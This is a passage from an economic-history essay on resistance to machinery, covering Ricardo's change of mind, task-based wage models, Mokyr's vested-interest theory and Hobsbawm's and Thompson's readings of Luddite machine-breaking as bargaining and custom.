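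Events in Lancashire then seemed to prove the manufacturers right. Cotton grew from about 1 per cent of British output in the early 1780s to 7 or 8 per cent by 1811–13. The number of handloom weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 240,000 in 1820, including many former spinners. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, wrote that workers made no more attempts to stop spinning machines after 1779 because the growing trade soon absorbed anyone the machines displaced. Many economists of the time concluded that every machine would be as painless for workers. If the rioters had reached Cromford and kept the machines out for good, handloom weavers would not have had their best years.

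The Hammonds' account covers the cotton trade, but women in villages across Britain also spun wool and flax, and machines took over that work too. Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that about 700,000 people, 8 per cent of the population, spun by hand around 1770. In 1851 the spinning factories employed less than 1 per cent of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Even at their peak, cotton's handloom weavers were only about a third as numerous as the hand spinners of 1770. Of 1,563 parishes that answered a government survey in the 1830s, 34 per cent reported little or irregular work for women, and 14 per cent reported none.

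Humphries and Schneider (2018) explain in *Stranded spinsters* why the women did not move into the new jobs. The early mills stood beside rivers in the Peak District and south-west Lancashire, far from most spinners' homes. The mills offered few jobs for husbands, and many owners filled the places with workhouse orphans. Much of the extra weaving work went to men.

Schneider relies on descriptions because nobody counted the unemployed. Demand for farm labour was also falling in the arable counties, so the loss of spinning cannot explain all of the idleness that parishes reported. But some parishes blamed the loss of spinning without being asked about it, and spinning had disappeared from every place he could compare between 1770 and the 1830s. Both accounts can be right if the gains depended on where spinners lived. Spinners around Bolton lived next to the new looms, and those who rioted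 there in 1779 probably misjudged their district's prospects, but a woman spinning wool in an East Anglian village would have been right to fear the same machines.

### Ricardo changes his mind

Ricardo probably formed his early opinion during the best years of handloom weaving, between about 1780 and 1800. In 1817 John Barton, who published a pamphlet on the condition of the labouring classes that year, wrote to Ricardo arguing that machines could reduce the demand for labour, and Ricardo rejected the argument. In 1819, as a new member of Parliament, Ricardo told the Commons that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labour". In 1821 he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his *Principles* and announced that his opinions had undergone "a considerable change". That June he wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work labour then did, there would be no demand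 for labour.

Acemoglu and Johnson think events changed Ricardo's mind about machinery. The number of power looms rose from 2,400 in 1813 to 14,150 in 1820 as handloom weavers' pay collapsed, and Ricardo sat on a Commons committee that heard evidence about poverty. This evidence is circumstantial, and they concede that no one has found a particular moment when he changed his mind. His new reasoning closely resembles Barton's, and his chapter on machinery argues from an imaginary business and doesn't mention distressed weavers.

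The imaginary business farms and makes necessities. Its owner has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays for labour. In an ordinary year the workers produce food and goods worth £15,000. The owner takes £2,000 as profit, a 10 per cent return on his capital, and keeps £13,000 to pay for next year's labour. He then has half the workers build a machine.

| | Ordinary year | Year the machine is built | Following year |
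|---|---|---|---|
| Spent on wages | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and goods produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Machine produced | none | £7,500 | none |
| Owner's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

Nobody loses a job during the year the machine is being built. But the workers have made only £7,500 worth of food and goods, and once the owner has taken his £2,000 profit, he has £5,500 left for wages, 58 per cent less than before. His capital is still £20,000, because the machine makes up the difference. From then on, the machine and the remaining workers need to produce only £7,500 a year to replace the £5,500 and yield the same profit, so the owner has no reason to mind that total output has halved.

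Ricardo later admitted he had wrongly assumed that a country's gross produce (everything it makes) must rise whenever its net produce (the part left for profits and rent) does. Employment depends on gross produce, but owners base their decisions on net produce, so an owner can gain from a change that leaves workers without jobs.

Ricardo acknowledged that his example makes the loss look larger and more sudden than it would usually be, because inventions arrive gradually and owners mostly buy machines out of new savings, not out of money already going to wages. Cheaper goods would also let the owner save more from the same £2,000, and Ricardo expected those savings to restore the demand for labour in time. If the machine was productive enough to keep total output from falling, every class would gain. Joel Mokyr and his co-writers, in a later work that Acemoglu and Johnson cite, stress this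 hopeful side of the chapter.

A more basic objection is that wages in the example come from a stock of goods set aside in advance, an idea economists later abandoned. Economists continued to study the puzzle, however, and *Ricardo on machinery* (Freni and Salvadori, 2019) lists writers who took it up between 1831 and the 1990s, including John Hicks and Paul Samuelson.

### Wages and the share of tasks

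The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have produced a modern version of the argument that does not need Ricardo's stock of goods. They treat production as a long list of tasks, some of which people do and some of which machines do. Automation moves a task from people to machines. In the simplest form of the model, spending divides evenly among the tasks, so workers' share of income equals the share of tasks they perform:

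wage = (share of tasks done by labour) × (output per worker)

If output per worker is £100 and people do 60 per cent of the tasks, the wage is £60. When machines take over enough tasks to cut that share to 50 per cent, the wage rises only if output per worker rises by more than 20 per cent, to above £120. With a rise of 10 per cent, the wage falls to £55 even though the country is richer.

A machine that costs only slightly less than the person it replaces is therefore bad for workers, because it takes the task away but adds almost nothing to output per worker. A machine that cuts costs enormously may raise output enough for wages to grow, as jobs increase in the tasks that people still do. New tasks also help by raising labour's share of all tasks. In the example, if new tasks lift that share from 0.5 to 0.55 while output per worker is £110, the wage is £60.50, slightly more than before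 the machines arrived.

Bessen objects to the weight Acemoglu and Restrepo place on the size of the productivity gain. Productivity in American textiles and steel grew at similar rates while those industries were adding workers and while they were shedding them, so he thinks demand matters more. But he counts jobs in single industries, while the equation concerns the average wage in a whole economy. An industry can lose workers while wages rise across the economy, and handloom weaving gained workers before 1820 while their pay fell. The equation also assumes that competition gives workers the full value of what they add. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers who lacked the vote and could not legally bargain together might get less.

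### The forecast about one trade

The lump-of-labour charge applies to anyone who believes that machines permanently reduce the total amount of work. Two centuries of growing employment are strong evidence against that belief, but they do not guarantee that employment will always recover. Recovery depends on people still doing some things better than machines, and with AI that may no longer be true.

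Few machine-breakers made such a sweeping claim. Lancashire's spinners told Parliament in 1780 that patent machines threatened them with a total loss of employment. The croppers wanted particular shearing frames taken down. Each group was making a forecast about its own trade, which can be right even if every offsetting effect works as economists hope. The shearing frame could finish any extra cloth people bought, so rising sales would not bring back the demand for men with hand shears.

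The knitters' case was less clear. A wide frame still needed a knitter, and cheap stockings might have sold well enough to keep the villages busy. That depended on how much sales of cut-ups would rise as their price fell, and Byron and Lauderdale had offered the Lords only opposite guesses about this.

Ricardo concluded that the workers' opinion that machinery often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error". He still thought no country could safely discourage machines, because owners would take their capital abroad, where it would employ no British workers, and foreign goods would undercut British ones. Manchester's cotton manufacturers had made a similar argument to the Commons in 1780. This argument is much stronger against banning a machine than against introducing it slowly or paying its operators more. But if Ricardo was right about capital, workers who had correctly foreseen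 their loss could still have made it worse by getting a machine banned.

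## The view that resistance is rational for a group and costly for everyone else

Ricardo warned that a country which discouraged machines would lose its capital to others. Mokyr, an economic historian, explains why it can still be rational for some groups to press for such policies. On his account, people resist a new technique when it makes something they own worthless and they cannot exchange what they own for a share in the replacement.

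### What owners can sell and workers cannot

Steam engines threatened the owners of water mills as well as workers. A mill on a good stretch of river earned extra income because such sites were few, and steam let competitors build elsewhere. Yet Mokyr finds the owners resisted only weakly. They lost money on their old mills but could buy steam engines, as mill owners in Lancashire did. Workers could not switch as easily, since a cropper with twenty years' practice at hand shears could not sell that skill to pay for learning another.

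Owners who cannot raise the money for new equipment are in much the same position as workers. Norwegian fishermen in the eighteenth century resisted fishing with multiple lines, which was more productive but needed boats and gear that only the better-off could afford. Mokyr also briefly mentions that artisans and self-employed producers in England rioted against factories even before the Luddites.

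Under Mokyr's theory, the small master dressers of Yorkshire would have been natural allies of the croppers, because the big mills were undercutting their shops too. But a master who took down his shearing frame in 1812 may have agreed with the croppers or merely feared a raid, so his conduct does not show which side he was on.

Employers with more influence turned to the law. Small shopkeepers in late nineteenth-century Germany persuaded the major states to put a special tax on department stores. *Technological Inertia in Economic History* (Mokyr, 1992) describes a German coalition of blacksmiths, horse breeders and railway investors that tried to slow the spread of the car. By 1914 Germany made and owned far fewer cars than France or Britain, even though the car was invented there. American meatpackers, threatened by refrigerated railway wagons, pushed for the meat inspection laws of 1890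 and 1891 in the name of protecting consumers. Mokyr suspects that many employers also disliked having to search constantly for improvements to stay in business.

### A machine that could make everyone better off

Suppose 100 hand workers each earn 20 shillings a week making cloth. A machine that costs 600 shillings a week lets 20 of them make the same amount of cloth, and each of the 20 now earns 10 shillings a week. The other 80 find jobs elsewhere, also at 10 shillings a week.

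| Shillings a week | By hand | With the machine | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of making the cloth | 2,000 | 800 | −1,200 |
| Earnings of the hundred workers | 2,000 | 1,000 | −1,000 |

The owners of the machine and the buyers of the cloth share the saving of 1,200 shillings, and how much reaches the buyers depends on competition. The workers lose 1,000, so society as a whole gains 200 a week. It gains because the 80 workers who left now produce 800 shillings' worth of other things, while the machine uses up only 600.

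The hundred workers are right to expect a loss and right that stopping the machine would prevent it. But stopping it would cost other people 1,200 shillings a week to save the workers 1,000.

It would be better for the winners to pay each of the hundred workers 11 shillings a week. They would hand over 1,100 shillings and keep 100, and each worker would have 21 shillings, one more than before. Any payment between 10 and 12 shillings leaves both sides better off, and a worker who received it would have no financial reason to break the machine.

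### Why nobody strikes the bargain

The workers would have to accept the machine first and then collect the money over many years. Once the machine is running, they have little left to bargain with, and whoever owes the payments gains by stopping them. A worker who expects to receive the 11 shillings with probability *p* has an average income of 10 + 11*p* shillings, which exceeds the original 20 only if *p* is above about 91 per cent. The Nottingham knitters had no reason to be that confident, because their hosiers could abandon a price agreement whenever they liked. Payment in advance would remove the risk, but ten years' worth would cost £28,600, and the machine saves only £3,120 a year.

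A government could guarantee the payments only if it could collect the money. Kocherlakota (2001), in *Building Blocks for Barriers to Riches*, analyses a society in which people can refuse to pay taxes but must pay the asking price for anything they buy. The only way to move money from one group to another is then to keep the product expensive. In the cloth example, buyers would have to pay 1,900 shillings for what used to cost 2,000. Such a small price cut attracts few new customers, and a machine with a high fixed cost is worth installing only if many people buy. Kocherlakota proves that such a society may rationally keep the worse method if most of the gains have to go to a small group, even though it would adopt the better one if everyone shared the gains equally. His assumption that governments cannot tax incomes at all is extreme, and he has in mind countries with large farm sectors.

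Even if someone could enforce the payments, the winners would still have to be organised. If 4,800 households buy the cloth and receive the whole saving, each gains 3 pence a week, while each hand worker loses 10 shillings. Few households would attend a meeting over 3 pence. *For Sale* (Bridgman, Livshits and MacGee, 2004) builds this imbalance into a model of lobbying. In the model, skilled workers can shut out of the trade anyone who does not contribute to the campaign against a machine. Those who would benefit from the machine cannot exclude anyone from cheaper goods, so each leaves the others to pay for a campaign, and nobody does.

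Workers who lose from a new machine do not always have the advantage in a fight over it. Mokyr (1992) notes that the power loom was as serious a threat to Britain's handloom weavers as any machine has been to any group, yet they could not slow its spread. He expects resistance to succeed when the losers live close together, belong to an old trade with tight social ties, and have acted together before.

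The remaining obstacle is that nobody may know in advance who will lose. Fernandez and Rodrik's *Resistance to Reform* (1991) shows how this uncertainty can defeat a change that most people would end up liking. In a version of their example in shillings, 60 of 100 people work in a trade that a reform will shrink and 40 in one that it will expand. The 40 will each gain 2 shillings a week. Of the 60, 20 will move to the growing trade and also gain 2 shillings each, while the other 40 will each lose 2.

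If everyone knew their own fate, the reform would pass by 60 votes to 40. But 60 of the 100 voters know only that one in three of their group will gain, so each expects to lose 8 pence on average and votes against, and the reform fails by 60 to 40. Nobody in the example is timid or misinformed about the total effect. A second vote would not correct the result, because people don't learn how they would have fared under a reform they rejected. They do find out when a reform passes, and can repeal it if most of them are disappointed.

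Fernandez and Rodrik apply this to South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments opened trade against the wishes of businesses that later became the policy's strongest defenders. They add that once the reform is in place, the new majority has a reason to break any promise to pay the losers. Ciccone (2004), in a comment also titled *Resistance to Reform*, replies that uncertainty can help a reform survive, because people move into the activities the reform rewards and then vote to keep it.

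This kind of uncertainty explains some cases of resistance to machines better than others. The croppers knew exactly whose work the shearing frame would take. The example is much closer to a technology that affects many trades at once and creates good jobs for a minority in each, when workers can't tell in advance who will get them.

### Voters and lobbies against new machines

Without a bargain, the losers have a reason to take the decision away from the market. A knitter who objected to cut-up stockings could refuse to buy them but could not stop others from doing so. Mokyr describes a society's choices about technology as a mixture of three procedures: the market, where people have influence in proportion to their spending; voting, where each person counts once; and decisions made for everyone by an authority such as a court, ministry or guild. Much political conflict is about which procedure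 applies, because each side can guess which would favour it.

Per Krusell and José-Víctor Ríos-Rull turned the voting case into a formal model. In an early draft, *Choosing Not To Grow* (1992), people live for three periods and can manage a technology only after working with it for two periods. Managers earn more if many young workers are willing to work under them. A newer technology draws some of the young away to train in it, so managers and those halfway to becoming managers vote for a tax so high that nobody adopts anything new. The young vote against the tax because they have no skill to protect. Older unskilled workers usually join them, because young people who leave to train no longer compete with them for labouring jobs. The result depends on how many people already have a stake in old technology, and a country that starts with too many stagnates permanently.

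The published version, *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth* (Krusell and Ríos-Rull, 1996), produces a long cycle instead. People who succeed with one technology gain enough influence to get the next one prohibited. Innovation resumes only as they leave the economy, and the new innovators then have their own technology to protect. The model fits a modern electorate or a self-governing trade much better than it fits the Luddites, who did not have the votes to prohibit a technology.

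Bridgman and colleagues study bribes instead of votes. In their model, the government cares about national output and contributions from lobbies, and it sells bans on new methods to groups of skilled workers. They find that bans become more common when each new technology improves less on the last, because a ban then reduces output less and the government accepts a smaller contribution for it. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model, machines that are only slightly better also do the least for wages, so workers would find it easiest to buy protection against the machines that benefit them least.

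Prescott and Parente (1997), in *Monopoly Rights*, model an economy in which a coalition of suppliers in every industry, such as its workers, controls who may work with the existing method. Industries then keep inferior technology and use it inefficiently. In the model, removing these monopolies could roughly triple output without any additional labour or capital, whereas earlier studies had put the cost of monopoly at a few per cent of output at most. The estimate assumes such monopolies throughout the economy, so it is a poor guide to the cost of resistance in one trade, such as the resistance to wide frames in Nottingham, which affected a much smaller part of the economy.

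Foreign competition limits what such coalitions can gain. Holmes and Schmitz (1995), in *Resistance to New Technology and Trade Between Areas*, imagine Europe banning the lean production methods of Japanese car makers through rigid work rules. If Europe also keeps out Japanese cars, its workers' old skills hold their value. Once the cars can enter, they displace European ones and the rules no longer protect anyone. Ricardo had made a similar point about foreign goods, but Holmes and Schmitz add a reason why skilled groups might agree to open the border. Each group loses its own protection but gains from cheaper goods when the other groups lose theirs. If the second effect is larger, free trade can replace the missing bargain, because no group has to trust another to pay.

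### Guilds and crowns

Craft guilds had the power to act on these motives for centuries. Mokyr sorts their rules into prices, procedures and participation. Fixed prices stopped an inventor from underselling other masters but let him keep any cost savings as profit. Rules on procedure prevented this by prescribing how to make the goods. Limits on entry and long apprenticeships kept out people who had learned to work differently. The historian S. R. Epstein has defended guilds for spreading technical knowledge and passing it on between generations. Mokyr accepts that they did this but argues that most guilds eventually became hostile to new methods.

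Mokyr's best English example of successful resistance is the 1551 ban on the gig mill, a ban that croppers later tried to preserve. He reports that the law held in practice until the last decades of the eighteenth century, although traces of the machine appear in the seventeenth under the name "mozing mill". In Nuremberg in 1561, a coppersmith invented an improved lathe. Under pressure from the guild of red-metal turners, the city council made him promise not to sell it outside his own craft and threatened to imprison anyone who did.

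Scribes' resistance to the printing press is a more famous case but a weaker one. Mokyr places it in the 1460s and says it was brief. He argues that printing had vast benefits and that the scribes could presumably find work as clerks. The printers who replaced them were much better at resisting new technology. In 1772 the master printers' guild of Basel took legal action that stopped Wilhelm Haas from building a heavier press with metal parts.

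Popular histories often say that Elizabeth I refused William Lee a patent for his stocking frame, invented around 1589, because it would ruin hand knitters. The speech they give her comes from accounts written long after her death. The frame did spread, and by 1663 its operators had a royal charter. In the seventeenth century, several European towns publicly banned the ribbon loom, which wove several ribbons at once. The evidence is weaker for the story that the mayor of Danzig had the loom's inventor secretly strangled or drowned. Karl Marx repeated it from a writer who was passing on another man's account.

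Rulers sometimes sided with innovators against the guilds. When three Paris coppersmiths designed a better helmet in the 1560s, the armourers stopped them by claiming an exclusive right to make defensive weapons, until Charles IX overruled the armourers. Mokyr thinks Britain had an advantage in the Industrial Revolution partly because its government consistently supported innovators, even though its workers resisted machines as workers elsewhere did. He believes resistance was more successful in France, but admits that the size of the difference is hard to test.

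### Does the theory fit the record?

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, object that groups who lost income from a major economic change have rarely managed to block it. They also question why a group would ban a machine, since a group strong enough to do so should also be strong enough to allow it and tax the proceeds. In the cloth example, workers who controlled the government could avoid losing 1,000 shillings a week by banning the machine, or they could allow it and take up to 1,200 from the winners.

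Acemoglu and Robinson's own explanation is that a powerful group blocks change when the change threatens its power. If the hundred workers expect to lose control of the government once the machine arrives, they can no longer count on collecting the 1,200. Banning the machine is then the better choice unless they have at least five chances in six of staying in charge. Acemoglu and Robinson use this reasoning to explain why landowners in Britain and Germany tolerated industry while those in Russia and Austria-Hungary obstructed it. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 kilometres of railway and the whole Russian empire had 501. Acemoglu and Robinson call their account of the difference speculative. In a later paper, *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2002), they conclude that elites rarely block development when they face strong competition for power or when their position is very secure.

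Acemoglu and Robinson are right about whole economies, but Mokyr's cases mostly concern single techniques, and a group can hold back one machine for generations without stopping industrialisation. Their argument also doesn't apply to workers without political power, who cannot tax the winners and so never face the choice between blocking and taxing. These workers can only make the machine expensive to use, as the Luddites did, at a high risk of failure.

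The evidence that resistance did economic harm is weaker than the theory. Mokyr says the woollen industry declined in the west of England, where workers organised well against machines. That fits his argument, but workers in a district already losing trade also have more reason to organise. In *Man Vs. Machine*, a review in Reason of a book on the Luddites, he suggests that the riots slowed the modernisation of the Nottinghamshire stocking industry, which the book calls one of the most backward in the country. Low wages could also have held it back by giving hosiers little reason to buy better machinery.

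The theory also assumes that society gains, which in the cloth example is true only if the 80 workers who leave find other work worth more than 7.5 shillings a week each. If they spend the first year unemployed, the workers as a group lose 1,800 shillings a week while the winners still gain 1,200. Society is then 600 a week worse off for that year, and at a gain of 200 a week afterward, it needs another three years to make up the loss. A delay that let the older workers retire in the trade would give up some of the gain but avoid much of the damage. Mokyr tends to assume that the total is positive, which is usually safe over a century but much less so over ten years. The owner would install the machine whether or not society gained, because the owner's accounts do not include the 80 workers' losses.

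Mokyr (1996), in *Innovation and Its Enemies*, allows that resistance may sometimes be a socially beneficial source of stability. Most new ideas fail, and a society that tried every one would waste a great deal. He suggests that constant redesign in the American aircraft industry after the First World War probably delayed a cheap, mass-produced plane. He also lists asbestos and lead paint among products that probably did more harm than good. These examples mostly concern untested products, though, unlike a shearing frame that reliably did a cropper's work.

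Mokyr also concedes that some opponents of a technology want a different version of it, and turn to politics because the market would lead to one that is worse for them. He observes that trade unions need not oppose machines. After 1945, unions in Sweden and Germany joined coalitions to raise productivity. They represented so many workers that their members gained more from cheaper and better goods than they lost in any one trade. Small craft unions, such as the boilermakers who restricted pneumatic tools in British shipyards after 1900, gained little from the wider benefits and could lose their whole trade.

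## The view that resistance is bargaining over terms

The Swedish and German unions that accepted new machines after 1945 did so in return for a share of the gains. In 1952 Hobsbawm argued that many earlier machine-breakers, who had no union to negotiate for them, had wanted something similar. If he was right, the fact that workers broke machines is weak evidence of what they thought of machinery.

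### Two kinds of machine-breaking

Hobsbawm thought that nineteenth-century economists and later historians of trade unions were both wrong to assume that early workers had lashed out blindly from misery. The economists believed that workers needed lessons in economic truth, and the historians believed that peaceful negotiation worked better than force. Hobsbawm replied by separating wrecking done to put pressure on an employer from wrecking done to oppose a new machine.

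Workers who wanted to put pressure on an employer attacked whatever he would miss. In 1802 the shearmen of Wiltshire, who finished woollen cloth as the Yorkshire croppers did, burned hayricks, barns and kennels belonging to unpopular clothiers and cut down their trees, as well as attacking their mills. Griffin describes how miners on strike at Long Benton, near Newcastle, destroyed pithead gear in 1789, and how strikers at some other collieries smashed the pumping engines to make sure that all work stopped. The machines cannot have been the grievance, since the pumps had not taken anyone's job and deep mining was impossible without them.

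A strike hurts an employer only if nobody else will do the work. Knitters lived in scattered villages, earned little and had no strike fund, so each had a reason to keep working while others stopped. Hobsbawm quotes an 1814 letter in which Nottingham's town clerk described the problem. The firm of J. and George Ray mostly employed men who owned their frames, so the frames stood idle when the men stopped work. Most hosiers rented out their frames and controlled the knitters through them, since they could take a frame from a striker and give it to someone else. Breaking the frame prevented this, and the clerk thought it was perhaps the best way to coerce such firms.

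Hobsbawm thought the method suited occasional pressure, as when an employer suddenly cut pay or when all the miners in a district renewed their yearly contracts at once. It was much less useful to a trade that had to defend its prices month after month. The Nottingham price agreements of 1811 broke down for this reason.

He accepted that workers also fought new machines because they were new, but he thought this hostility was rarer and more selective than people supposed, and part of a longer struggle over pay and jobs. The silk weavers of Spitalfields in London rioted in 1675 against looms that let one man do the work of nearly twenty. In 1719 they attacked people wearing printed calico, in 1736 they rioted against immigrants who worked below the usual rate, and in the 1760s they wrecked looms to resist pay cuts. Printers put up little resistance to the power presses that arrived after 1815,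 but they fought the later typesetting machines, which threatened to downgrade most of them.

The best evidence for his reading comes from Lancashire. The crowds who wrecked spinning machinery there between 1778 and 1780 spared jennies with 24 spindles or fewer and destroyed the larger ones, which only a factory could use. Small jennies also saved a great deal of labour, so the crowds can't have objected to saving labour as such. Acemoglu and Johnson quote the spinners telling a Commons committee in 1780 that jennies were in the hands of the poor and the patent machines mostly in the hands of the rich.

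Hobsbawm's argument is weaker at its broadest, where he says that the weavers who attacked machines and the weavers who attacked immigrants both wanted to control the market for their labour. Almost any riot by workers would fit that description, and controlling that market is also what Mokyr means by a group protecting its income. Hobsbawm makes a good case that wreckers knew what they were doing, but that doesn't settle whether other people could have tolerated their terms.

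### Custom and independence

Thompson (1963), in *Une armée de justiciers*, a French edition of his chapter on the Luddites, agreed that they were not acting blindly but refused to call their movement a primitive form of trade unionism. Its organisers and protectors could manage correspondence and money and send delegates as far as Ireland, and some had read Adam Smith. In his view, the Luddites were defending legal rights that Parliament was taking away.

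Thompson, quoted by Navickas, put Luddism at the "crisis point in the abrogation of paternalist legislation", the old laws under which magistrates could set wages and enforce apprenticeships. Parliament repealed the woollen industry's rules in 1809, and in 1813 and 1814 it abolished the Elizabethan rules on apprenticeship and the magistrates' power to fix a minimum wage. The knitters' and weavers' demands were feasible, since the silk weavers of Spitalfields had a legal minimum wage for fifty years from 1773.

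Cotton weavers had tried to get the same protection. In 1811 about 40,000 people in Manchester, 30,000 in Scotland and 7,000 in Bolton signed petitions for a minimum wage. A committee of Lancashire weavers pointed out that Parliament already regulated the price of corn and had raised the pay of magistrates and clergy. It asked whether MPs would have been so indifferent if the weavers had held 70,000 votes.

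Weavers in Glasgow went to court instead and won their case at great expense, but the manufacturers refused to pay the rates the magistrates had set. The weavers responded in November 1812 with an orderly strike from Aberdeen to Carlisle. Their leaders, who had taken legal advice at every step, went to prison for four to eighteen months. These arrests came months too late to have caused the attacks on Lancashire's steam looms, but they suggest that the Lancashire men were right to doubt the legal route.

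Thompson also thought that statistics of wages and prices left out much of what workers were fighting about. He reprints an address from a strike in 1818, in which a Manchester cotton spinner explains why spinners' freedom to change employers did them so little good. The large masters had agreed not to hire any man until they knew that his last master had discharged him. Small masters with twenty or thirty workers had once offered an alternative, but they could not afford steam engines and had gone out of business. The spinner's wife had earned 8 to 12 shillings a week cleaning cotton at home, until a machine took over the work and left her only a factory job at 4 or 5.

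Thompson concluded that the most bitter disputes were often more about custom, justice, independence and security than about pay. The great strike in the north-eastern coalfield in 1831, for instance, concerned security of employment, company shops and child labour. These concerns complicate the idea of a bargain. In the earlier cloth example, 11 shillings a week would have left every hand worker financially better off with the machine than without it. Some workers might still have refused the money if it came with a factory bell and a foreman. An economist who counted only wages would have called them irrational.

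Thompson accepted that industrialisation would have brought suffering and destroyed valued ways of life under any social system. He also accepted that the protective laws had often punished workers, and that a state that protected every trade may never have been more than an ideal. Custom is therefore a doubtful measure of what workers had lost, though it helps explain why they felt cheated and not merely unlucky.

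In *Before the Luddites*, Adrian Randall (1991) traced the same attitudes in the woollen trades of the West of England and Yorkshire between 1776 and 1809, and argued that resistance to machinery had a long history there. He thought it came from a community culture hostile to economic individualism, the belief that people should be free to pursue their own profit however they choose. The attitude also appears in a Nottingham poster of November 1811 that Randall quotes in his later work. It accused a hosier, Charles Lacy, of making £15,000 from "fraudulent" cotton net and reducing 700 workers to poverty. Other knitters assured the hosiers that they wanted only "a reciprocal Advantage in the Trade".

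The historian Maxine Berg complained that other historians treated machine-breaking as separate incidents, cut off from the national debate about machinery. Griffin thinks her criticism implied that machine-breakers had not thought deeply about machinery, and that Randall refuted this. The framework knitters of Leicester had certainly thought about it, and in 1817 they resolved that cutting wages to undersell foreign manufacturers meant "to gain one customer abroad, and lose two at home", because badly paid workers could not buy British goods. They were guessing at these numbers, and a trade that exported most of its output might gain more customers than it lost.

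### Yorkshire and the villages

The bargaining view fits Nottinghamshire much better than Yorkshire, where Randall calls the conflict "much more directly that of man versus machine". Rowbottom, the Eastwood hosier, could have kept his frames by meeting the demands in the threatening letter he received, but the letter to Smith, near Holmfirth, mentioned no wage he could pay to keep his.

A letter to Thomas Garside, a Stockport manufacturer, is harder to classify. The writer, who signed himself "General Justice", gave Garside a week to remove his dressing machines, which prepared yarn for steam looms. He said he would rather not burn the factory, because blameless masters also worked in the building. This was careful targeting, but he also promised to destroy dressing machines and steam looms, "Let Who Will be the Owners". This is hard to reconcile with Hobsbawm's suggestion that some workers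 objected to machines only in the hands of capitalists.

The croppers could still have bargained over how fast the shearing frames spread and who compensated the men they replaced. *The Making of the English Working Class* mentions proposals in Yorkshire to introduce the machines gradually while displaced men found other work, or to tax machine-finished cloth at sixpence a yard and spend the money on the unemployed. No employer or minister took up these proposals, so we don't know how many croppers would have settled for them.

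Even in Nottinghamshire, disciplined negotiation describes the town better than the countryside. Roberts places only sixteen of the county's 123 episodes of frame-breaking in Nottingham. He argues that neither trade unionism nor appeals to the law played a central part in the villages. He counts seventeen cases of arson between October 1811 and February 1812, compared with fourteen threatening letters. Knitters were also losing other ways of getting by as landowners enclosed common land, poor relief stayed low and food prices rose. Their complaints about pay, cut-ups and frame rents predated 1811, so they cannot alone explain why the attacks started then.

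Arson can be a bargaining tactic when workers burn a hosier's haystack, and Hobsbawm's Wiltshire shearmen used it that way. Arson against a farmer or miller whom people blame for the price of bread fits the bargaining view much less well. Roberts finds some such attacks, although he admits that the evidence connecting Luddism with food prices is only suggestive. Navickas goes further and objects to treating Luddism as a stage on the way to modern trade unions, but she still thinks that workers usually chose their targets with care and used wrecking alongside strikes and negotiation.

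Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, argue that fear of machines was a smaller cause of the riots than people usually believe. If so, the Luddites were not blind technophobes, and hunger, lost markets and falling pay would account for much of their misery. This supports Hobsbawm's view that machine-wrecking in the Midlands was mostly a method of bargaining, but it counts against remembering the Luddites mainly as victims of automation.

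Thompson thought that war, closed markets and expensive bread helped to explain when Luddism broke out but not the form it took, since hungry people in many other regions rioted for food without attacking machines. Griffin's dates support the point about timing, because the large outbreaks of machine-breaking in England came in 1811, 1816, 1826 and 1830, all years of economic crisis. But general distress does not explain why people in Yorkshire and Lancashire chose to attack new machines.

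### The workers left outside the bargain

Workers who bargain over terms also decide who benefits from them. In the stocking trade, this worked against women and "colts", workers who had not served a full apprenticeship. Griffin notes that almost all machine-breakers were men. In 1736 the Spitalfields weavers attacked immigrants who were also poor workers.

This was not unique to machine-breakers. Rule, in *British Trade Unionism, 1750-1850*, describes the early unions as essentially organisations of skilled workers, for whom excluding the unskilled was a central concern and almost a reason to exist. In the 1830s, when the social reformer Robert Owen's ideas were most popular, unions seemed at times about to admit labourers and women, but they did not, and by 1850 their attitudes towards women had hardened. Unskilled workers had hardly any unions until the 1880s.

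Undercutting was a real problem for the skilled men. Hosiers employed women and colts because they could pay them less, and a trade cannot hold its price while some of its members will work for half of it. Demanding the full price for every worker would have addressed this. Barring women instead protected men's jobs at women's expense, at a time when hand spinning was disappearing.

However, some Luddites, or people acting in their name, may have thought that the trade's prices protected women too. In April 1812 two men shot and wounded William Trentham, a Nottingham hosier. According to Randall, people said that he had cut the pay of two women and told them to "tell Ned Ludd" when they complained. Nobody stood trial for the shooting, so the motive is uncertain.

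### Machines that workers might have preferred

Later writers have extended the argument from pay to the design of machines. If workers object to how a particular machine affects them rather than to machinery in general, they may want a different machine.

The American historian David Noble examined such a choice in *Forces of Production* (1984). After the Second World War, engineers had two ways to automate the machine tools that cut metal parts. With record-playback, the machine recorded a skilled machinist's movements as he made a part by hand, then repeated them. With numerical control, programmers worked out the movements in an office and the machinist mainly watched. American industry adopted numerical control, with heavy funding from the Air Force. Noble argued that managers preferred it partly because it took control away from the shop floor.

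He took this as evidence that technical progress does not follow a single path and that workers had good reason to fight over which path their employers chose. His case is strong on what was possible but weaker on motives. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves that are very hard to cut by hand, and numerical control could make them. Managers may therefore have had a technical reason as well as a wish for control, and industry's choice of numerical control does not show how much each reason mattered.

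Gavin Mueller's *Breaking Things at Work* (2021) places less emphasis on finding a better machine. Mueller criticises socialists who thought machinery built for capitalists would serve workers once it changed owners. He argues that fights against machines help workers recognise their common interests, and that the aim should be to slow technological change. In *Blood in the Machine* (2023), Brian Merchant compares the early factory owners with companies such as Uber. He argues that both used new technology to get around rules that protected workers, which is close to what the knitters said about wide frames and apprenticeships.

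Their case for slowing things down has the same weakness as the guilds' rules. Customers who would have bought cheaper cloth or taxi rides also have an interest in the result, but they take no part in a dispute between a firm and its workers. Merchant's argument is easier to defend, because asking a new firm to obey existing labour law does not stop anyone from using its technology.

### Power and the division of the gains

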